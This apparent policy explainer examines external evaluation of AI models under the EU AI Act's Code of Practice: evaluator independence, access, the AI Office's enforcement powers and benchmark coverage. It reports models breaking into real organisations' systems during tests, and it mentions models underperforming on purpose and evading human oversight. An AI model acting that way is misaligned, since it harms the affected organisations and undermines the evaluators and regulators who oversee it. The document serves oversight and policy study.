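A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must normally let outside organisations, as well as its own staff, test a model with systemic risk. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the AI Act recommends outside testing but does not require it. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, so the signatories have committed to more than the article states. Meta, which did not sign, could try to convince the AI Office that its internal tests are enough. It might not succeed, because the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes outside evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risks under Article 55.

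### When the Code requires an outside evaluation

Appendix 3.5 of the Code applies to each systemic risk separately. The hypothetical developer therefore needs outside evaluators to test for cyber offence and for the three other risks it must assess, although one organisation could cover several of them if it had the expertise.

A provider does not need an external evaluator for a risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It is also exempt if it fails to appoint "adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must also promptly notify the evaluators it has identified.

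Because the search must be "early", a company cannot start it a week before launch and then claim that no evaluator was available. A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, would take eight weeks. The developer could save time by searching while the model was still in training.

A failed search does not delay the release. The provider only has to consider the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code does not specify how much this should affect the decision. The provider might lower its limit for the hacking test from 15% to 12%, or it might conclude that its safety margin was already wide enough.

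While the Code was still in draft, the European think tank interface proposed allowing an exemption only after an unsuccessful four-week search. The final text includes a search of about that length but also exempts similarly safe models.

To be "adequately qualified", an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. The developer is the first to judge whether an evaluator meets these criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, believes few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It may be right, but its members would find it easier to claim the exemption if the AI Office agreed. High standards for evaluators could also have the unwanted effect of making the exemption easier to claim, because excluding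 more candidates makes it more plausible that none was available.

The AI Office can later check a provider's claim that it was exempt from using an external evaluator. A provider that didn't use one must explain in its Model Report why it was exempt, and a provider that did must explain there why it chose that evaluator.

### Access, time and the right to publish

The Code also gives outside evaluators a role after release, when signatories must provide an adequate number of them with free access to the model. The rules differ in the two periods:

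| Subject | Tests before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Whatever the test needs, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable version on sale and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
| Time | Enough for the test; at least 20 business days for most | No figure |
| Publication | The evaluator decides, within its confidentiality agreements | The company can normally delay it by at most 30 business days |
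| Retaliation by the company | No specific rule | Forbidden if the evaluator meets certain conditions |

The 20 business days before release are only an example, so a developer can argue for less. Refusing access to the version with the fewest safeguards would be harder. In the invented hacking test, that version solved almost twice as many tasks as the ordinary one.

The developer may require background checks for anyone who could access the model's unreleased parameters. It must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission, because it could use the evaluator's questions to train the model to pass the next test. However, this restriction may prevent the developer from seeing when a test is going wrong.

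Independent evaluators have the least protection before a model is released, when their findings could matter most. An evaluator that finds a serious danger at that stage keeps control over whether to publish, but a confidentiality agreement, which it probably had to sign to get access, may prevent publication. After release, the company must not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their tests or publications. Evaluators keep this protection only if they follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws and do not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully use sensitive user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

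### Four days at OpenAI and eleven weeks at Anthropic

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but according to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days, a fifth of the time the Code considers appropriate for most tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, which is at most ten business days.

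This does not prove that OpenAI broke its commitment. OpenAI could argue that a narrow test needed less time, and the AI Office would have to decide whether four days were "adequate". But in four days an evaluator might complete only a quick first test, like the one that made the model look harmless in the hacking example.

A late test also limits what the company can do with a bad result. If the evaluator finds a problem two days before launch, the company can only postpone the launch, restrict the model or release it anyway. Unlike a notified body, the evaluator cannot stop the launch. But the company must describe in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced the decision, so the AI Office should be able to see if a company regularly ignores such findings.

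Evaluators sometimes get much more time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company's AI development was progressing, a task not directly comparable with testing one model before launch. In November they concluded that progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work.

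Readers could not check this conclusion, because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Under the Code, Anthropic could redact its own Model Report for the AI Office only where national security law required it. But an evaluator's separate report may not reach the Office in full, because the company only has to include what confidentiality agreements allow.

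### Who the evaluators are and how they are funded

Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, estimates there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Many of the best known are non-profits, but consultancies have begun to enter the field. Governments also test models through institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute.

| Evaluator | Type | What it evaluates | Funding and access |
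|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Whether models can complete long tasks alone, speed up AI research or undermine tests | No payment from developers, but free use of some models; "employee-like" access for six staff at Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological capabilities | Four business days with GPT-6 Astra |
| Accenture | Consultancy | Anthropic's models and safety, from inside the company | "Employee-like" access; other business with Anthropic |
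| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Capabilities and safeguards of frontier models | Public money; no legal power to demand access |

METR has the widest reach. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes a 2026 risk assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising money, so more funding alone would not quickly produce more evaluators.

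Other organisations test for different dangers. Redwood Research, for instance, concentrates on the risk of people losing control of AI. A developer that needs evaluators for all four compulsory risks may therefore have to hire several small organisations at once, each of which may also be working for the developer's competitors.

Who should pay independent evaluators is still unsettled. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, arguing that the field needs a viable business model. The Code does not provide one or specify who pays the evaluators' salaries.

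There has been more progress on methods. In July 2026 a network of government institutes that includes the EU agreed on guidance for third-party evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's capabilities and make results comparable. A small evaluator can follow it without the developer's permission but still has to negotiate for time and access.

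### Independence in a small field

The European Commission's official text of the Code defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

The definition does not ban fees outright, so someone has to decide when a fee creates dependence. If a developer pays €500,000 for a cyber evaluation, the fee would be half the annual income of a non-profit that takes in €1 million, but only 0.005% of the income of a consultancy that takes in €10 billion. The consultancy is far more independent by this measure, but if it also earns €50 million a year by helping customers adopt the developer's models, an unwelcome finding could cost it a hundred times the evaluation fee.

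In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. In their view, Andersen overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. They also cite research finding that such incentives shift audit results in management's favour. They see further conflicts of interest among AI evaluators who used to work for a developer and still own its shares, or who might later get a job there.

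Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles that of the consultancy in the example. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

Later that month, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want to exclude evaluators that have other significant business with a developer or whose pay depends on their findings. They also want several organisations to evaluate each company, so that one evaluator's bias or blind spot matters less. Some signatories work for evaluators that could gain from keeping consultancies out, but the rule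 against other business is still sensible, given the auditors' experience.

A ban on payments would not remove every conflict of interest. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, yet it has disclosed that free use of their products and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". The Code requires signatories to provide much of this access, which should make it harder for a developer to withdraw it as punishment. But the developer can still choose a different evaluator for its next model.

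Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. Its policy is now to weigh an evaluator's skills against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. The alternative is to hire people who have never worked with frontier models, but they may not notice when a model underperforms on purpose.

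Government institutes face the same shortage of experts. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter praised the UK institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Public funding removes the need to please a paying client, but it doesn't remove the pressure on these recruits to please their former colleagues.

METR also works for the regulator. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help its staff recognise signs of models evading human oversight. If METR tested a model for its developer and then advised the AI Office on the same model, it would be helping to judge its own work. The Office could prevent this by asking a different contractor for advice on that model.

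An evaluator inside a company also depends on what the staff tell it. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The Code discourages retaliation against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities but has no similar provision for those who speak to an evaluator. The signatories of the open letter want evaluators to be able to talk candidly with individual employees, and a contract could protect both the evaluator and the employee in such conversations.

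### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, misconfigured third-party tests let AI models reach real organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

An evaluator must therefore be able to contain a model as well as measure it. The Code requires information security protocols and experience in testing models, but its list of qualifications does not expressly include the ability to keep a test isolated from real networks. This ability is especially important when the evaluator has a version of the model with few safeguards. Because the developer is not allowed to analyse the test without permission, the evaluator may be the only one able to notice a problem in time.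 A contract could let the developer monitor network connections without seeing the test questions.

### The AI Office's proposed scoring system

The AI Office has been discussing external evaluations with specialists since before the Code was finished. Participants in its December 2024 and April 2025 workshops could join a Network of Evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the network had reviewed existing third-party assessments to help the Commission prepare rules on conducting model evaluations.

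On 15 July 2026, the Office held an online workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. Of the 20 organisations it selected, 19 attended. In its report of 21 October, the European Commission states that the Office wants to develop a system for scoring evaluators and to share at least parts of it.

The proposed criteria fall into two groups:

- **Qualification:** knowledge of the risk in question and the skills to evaluate models for it.
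- **Independence:** freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational influence.

A developer could have financial influence over an evaluator through fees or shares, managerial influence through a seat on its board, and operational influence by deciding which tests it may run.

The participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested ways to clarify the scoring, particularly the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Their approval carries less weight because the Office selected them partly for their experience in evaluating models, and some may later be scored under the same system. However, they also know better than most how a developer can pressure an evaluator.

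A scoring system also has to specify whether expertise can make up for weak independence. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for qualification and 4 for independence, while another scores 6 on both. If the Office added the scores, the first evaluator would win, 13 to 12. If it required at least 5 on each, only the second would qualify. Separate minimums seem safer, since skill doesn't help if the evaluator keeps quiet about what it finds. But they would exclude some of the most experienced people in a field that has few of them.

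The October report sets out the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. It gives developers some idea of how the Office might judge their choice of evaluator, but no presumption of conformity. Its scope is also limited. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded from the discussion the requirements for experts whom the Commission itself appoints to evaluate a model.

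The Office plans another workshop for January 2027, on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work within a company for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks what evaluators should be able to see, such as models the company uses only internally, training data and records of incidents. It also asks when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing material affects the conclusions. Such a statement would have helped readers of METR's study of Anthropic.

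Other questions are whether people who move between companies and evaluators should observe a cooling-off period, and whether individual evaluators should rotate regularly. Rotation would help keep evaluators from becoming too close to the staff they assess, but each replacement would need time to learn how the company works. The Office has not yet decided whether embedded evaluators should receive public grades, or whether it should award those grades itself.

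## How the AI Office can test models itself

An outside evaluator can usually test a model in depth only if the developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has not needed that agreement. It can test a general-purpose model itself or have independent experts do so, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine.

The table lists the Commission's powers over model providers from mildest to most severe, starting with the informal talks that usually come first. Some articles name the Commission and others name the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

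| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | None | Discuss the provider's tests and safeguards |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | 92 | Demand access to the model and test it |
| Measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

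### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office regards technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The talks began in 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules. The Office plans to continue them and to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. A company may speak more openly when it does not risk a fine, but the public does not learn what the Office asked for or whether it got it.

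*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The developer in the hacking example had to attach only five random samples per evaluation to its Model Report, but the Commission could formally request the records of all 1,000 tasks.

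A legal article on Mondaq describes searching a company's premises and interviewing its staff as powers over the AI systems that the Office supervises. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention either power. The Office may therefore have stronger powers to investigate a developer's CV-sorting tool than to investigate the model the tool runs on.

### Two grounds for evaluating a model

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows an evaluation on either of two grounds:

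- **Compliance:** the Office may evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess whether the provider meets its duties.
- **Systemic risk:** the Office may investigate EU-level risks from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts.

In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its approval.

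*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents insufficient information and a panel alert as the two triggers for an evaluation. Article 92 is broader, because the phrase "in particular" makes the alert an example rather than a condition. If security researchers showed that the invented developer's filter no longer worked, the Office could start an evaluation without waiting for the panel or first requesting documents.

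Before it demands access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. This is a formal version of the technical talks, and the Act also allows it before the Office requests information or a measure. It might save the Office from repeating a test the provider has already done well.

### What access the Office can demand

Article 92 names only two forms of access, source code and APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses a model). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, has a longer list. The second column gives examples of how an evaluator could use each form.

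| Form of access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model tasks and record its answers |
| Internal access | Test versions that only the developer's staff can use |
| Source code | Check how a safety filter works |
| Model weights (its parameters) | Train the model further to see what it can do when it no longer refuses |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine how the developer runs and protects the model |
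| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Look inside the model during a task and alter what happens there |

The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if it is necessary for the evaluation. The only general limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A notified body, by contrast, may ask for a system's parameters only as a last resort.

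The Commission's decision must specify the access required, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, without which a company could grant access but still make a thorough test impractical. The invented hacking test had 1,000 tasks with ten attempts each, or 10,000 runs. It would take 50 days if the developer allowed the Office only 200 runs a day, and five days at 2,000 a day.

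The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Like the Code's limits on recording outside tests, this keeps the test questions secret but may make it harder for the developer to notice an accident.

Giving the Office a copy of the model's parameters would create another copy that someone could steal. The Office could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's own servers, which the regulation also allows.

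### Who tests for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through public procurement or through an open call, from which it may compile a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should be the quickest route in an emergency. However, the panel can also issue the alert that leads to an evaluation, so the same expert could contribute to the alert and then test the model.

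To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. For instance, METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic, and the Commission would have to decide how much that mattered for a test of an Anthropic model or a competitor's.

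Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment. A developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The appointment can end if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard makes it harder for a developer to delay a test by disputing who runs it.

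### Measures after an evaluation

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure, where they are necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
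- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could fine a developer that skipped its hacking tests, but this item gives no clear basis for ordering the developer to run them. The Commission could instead test the model itself and require safeguards if the results were worrying enough. The Office's ability to run a convincing test therefore matters for enforcement as well as for research.

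Withdrawal is the most severe measure, but it does not expressly depend on an evaluation. The Commission would probably still want test results before withdrawing a model, because a court could ask whether a lighter measure would have been enough.

A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The invented developer might promise to keep its strongest cyber functions restricted to vetted security companies, and the Commission could make that promise binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. He warns that if the Office accepted vague assurances, other developers would conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation. The Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed if a company breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

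An evaluation that takes several weeks may be too slow if a dangerous model is about to go on sale. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this only if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and it also has initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

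A developer might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures and authorise the Commission only to set detailed arrangements and safeguards. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so the regulation only specifies when it can act quickly.

### Fines and the developer's defence

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine whether a provider breaks one of its duties, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to its model or fails to carry out a measure. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

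Article 101 caps fines at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover. But any fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account commitments the company has made, including those under a code of practice.

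The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The company has no right to see the Commission's file before it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance may read the unredacted documents, and they may not share the contents with the company. An outside expert might therefore find a bug in the Office's hacking test that the company's own engineers could not see.

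The rules also protect the secrets of companies that supply information, which the Commission may disclose only under these procedures. The Commission can require a company to identify what is secret and explain why. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, the company has a week to object before disclosure.

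The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the period. The total is normally limited to ten years.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described what it wanted to know about safety and security:

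- how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give external evaluators
- how they follow up safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The answers on access could show the Office whether tests as short as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra are normal.

The requests followed the summer's incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission would not say whether either company received a formal request.

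Published accounts disagree on when the Commission sent the requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, gives 24 August. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had acted "this week", which rules out the 29th and fits Monday the 24th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the following weekend.

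It is also unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most or all of these companies appear to have been asked about copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler likewise describes the Article 55 questions as additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

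Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. The Office has therefore not necessarily overlooked a company that received no request.

The companies had to reply, although the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and the Commission's spokesman also calls them simple requests in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. The article on Mondaq explains that a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered when it concerns the AI systems that the Office supervises. But Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

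Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not answer the first. The Commission may intend to do this, but neither article requires a second request.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not establish a violation. No result seems to have become public by December. A wait of several months would not be unusual. Christoph recalls that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

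### Whether the Office has enough people

According to a June 2026 report, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. Financial Express reported that the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office at the end of July. The Office would have 78 safety staff if the 140 did not already include the new staff and all of them went to work on safety, but some have probably gone to other work.

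If the Office kept to the Code's 20 business days and assigned two people to each of the four compulsory risks, testing one model would occupy eight people, a fifth of the original 40, for about a month. The Office could do this for a few models a year, but it would struggle to test every major release while the same staff also read Model Reports and handled requests for information.

The Office's new responsibility for AI systems adds to its work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

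Outside specialists can fill part of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members who can warn the Office about risks and carry out evaluations. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The adviser appears to be Professor Abate, an engineer and computer scientist whose biography is in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

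The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety. One part of the tender covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, which are especially hard to test because they use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission has hired METR, possibly under the same tender. Contractors can supply tests and expertise, but the Office still needs enough staff of its own to notice when a contractor's test is weak.

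There is no public record of the AI Office having evaluated a model itself by December 2026. It could have done so without announcing it, since Article 92 does not require publication.

The closest known cases date from before the Commission could demand access. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model. The Commission's spokesman would not say whether it had asked Anthropic for access. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no legal power to demand access.

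## Which tests would satisfy the regulator

By December 2026 the AI Office had not published a list of tests that are enough to satisfy Article 55, so each developer has to judge for itself whether its evidence is sufficient. The evidence may fall short because the test doesn't measure the risk, because the evaluators ran it badly, or because the result, though reliable, isn't good enough to justify a release.

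A developer that confuses precision with relevance can spend a lot of money on the wrong problem. Running a general knowledge quiz ten thousand times gives a very precise score but almost no evidence about whether the model can break into a hospital's network.

### The guidance so far

Companies that have signed the Code have the most guidance. The European Commission has announced that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so the conditions in Appendix 3 are the closest thing they have to an official standard. But Appendix 3 covers how to run an evaluation and leaves the choice of test to the provider.

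The AI Office has added some detail in meetings of the Signatory Taskforce. The CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a civil society summary of the third meeting, reports that participants discussed how companies should forecast the capabilities of future models and how they can identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. These discussions help a company decide what to test for, but not which test to use.

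The most detailed recent guidance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check each risk, and includes a checklist. The Commission has also reported on who may act as an external evaluator. Developers therefore have more official advice on who should be responsible for a hacking test than on what the test should contain.

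Mätzler reads the Commission's first requests for information as a sign of what the AI Office expects from providers. But the safety questions the Commission has made public do not mention a minimum score for models.

The Office is still collecting views on basic questions. For its January 2027 workshop, the European Commission asks experts which systemic risks evaluators can best assess from inside a company and which systems they could not adequately assess that way.

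### Whether common benchmarks measure the risks

Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It is cheap to run, and its scores are easy to compare. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether well-known benchmarks cover the risks in the Code.

The researchers began with the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to present false information as fact (hallucination). They then reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used. They chose five of these benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard academic questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

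There were too many questions to label them all by hand, so human experts labelled a sample of 597, noting which capabilities and propensities each question tested. Three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two labellers reach. For example, if they would agree on 60% of questions by chance and actually agree on 90%, they reach 30 of the possible 40 percentage points, which is a kappa of 0.75. Gemini then labelled the full set.

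Prandi and colleagues also decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four compulsory risks, because the Code does not link them. The last column of the table shows the questions most closely related to the risk.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions directly on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
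| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on these capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The 88.2% is much less reassuring than it looks. Gemini counted most factual questions as tests of hallucination, since a wrong answer is a false statement, and the researchers counted hallucination as part of manipulation. So a question about the capital of Australia can count as a test of manipulation, even though a model could know every capital and still be good at deceiving people. The total also counts questions with several labels more than once.

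The method has other weaknesses. Over half of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The count of 115,700 MMLU questions includes about 100,000 practice questions meant for training, while the test whose results developers report has only about 14,000. Gemini also labelled 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. This is probably a labelling error, since the exam consists of academic questions, and the experts' sample included only 30 of them that could have revealed it.

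The choice of benchmarks matters most, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and specialised tests of dangerous capabilities. Their survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, but these are not among the six benchmarks in the study. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR. The zeros in the table therefore do not mean that nobody tests for loss of control.

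The study shows that a developer cannot satisfy the Code with the scores it puts in its launch announcement. Even allowing for large labelling errors, 31 questions on offensive cyber skills would not amount to a serious test of cyber offence. The hypothetical developer would do better to start from its scenario, in which criminals find an unknown flaw in hospital software, and choose a test that requires the model to find such flaws.

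### Four qualities of a well-run test

A relevant test can still give a misleading result. While the Code was being drafted, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposed four qualities that evaluations should have.

Internal validity means the result is true within the test itself. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which one model got noticeably different scores across ten runs of the same graduate-level science questions. If the developer's model solved 110 hacking tasks on Monday and 130 on Tuesday, reporting only Monday's result would be misleading. Repeated runs and larger samples reduce the problem.

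A test has external validity if its result holds outside the test setting. Meta tested how often its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but anyone could download the model and cheaply train it to stop refusing. Even if the test measured the original model accurately, it was poor evidence about the version a criminal would use.

Reproducibility requires that evaluators get consistent results when they repeat a test with the same data, code and conditions. For the hacking test, the developer would have to keep the task files, the instructions to the model, the versions of all tools and the settings that control random choices. Paskov and colleagues recommend releasing such material securely. If it were published openly, the tasks could end up in the next model's training data.

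The remaining quality, portability, means that other organisations can run the test on their own equipment and on other models without rebuilding it. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software and METR's Task Standard, a common format for test tasks, help with this. If the invented developer built its hacking test around tools that only its staff could operate, the AI Office would struggle to run the same test on a competitor's model.

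Appendix 3 requires validity and reproducibility but does not expressly require portability. This gap affects the regulator more than the developer, because a developer can soundly assess its own model with a test that nobody else can use.

Realism can also conflict with reproducibility. An expert who spends a week improvising attacks on a chatbot may behave much like a real attacker, but another expert would try different attacks and get a different result. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility does not suit every evaluation, and ask evaluators to justify doing without it.

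### How much testing is proportionate

A developer could always run one more test, so Mougan and colleagues derive a way of deciding when to stop from the EU's legal principle of proportionality. This principle requires a regulator's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Their comparison of three hacking benchmarks suggests starting with the cheapest.

A suitable evaluation provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

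- It is realistic, with the incomplete information and unusual system settings that a real attacker would face.
- It is sensitive enough to register a change in ability, which it cannot do if every model gets nearly everything right or wrong.
- It is specific to the risk.
- It is rigorous by the standards of measurement science.

An evaluation is necessary if every less burdensome one would be less informative. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusiveness, such as having to give outsiders access to sensitive parts of the model. Suppose a quick test costs €10,000, a realistic one costs €100,000, and a third costs €150,000 but is no more informative than the realistic one. The AI Office would have no good reason to require the third. Whether the realistic test is worth ten times the price of the quick one is a question of balancing how dangerous the model seems against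 how much the company can afford.

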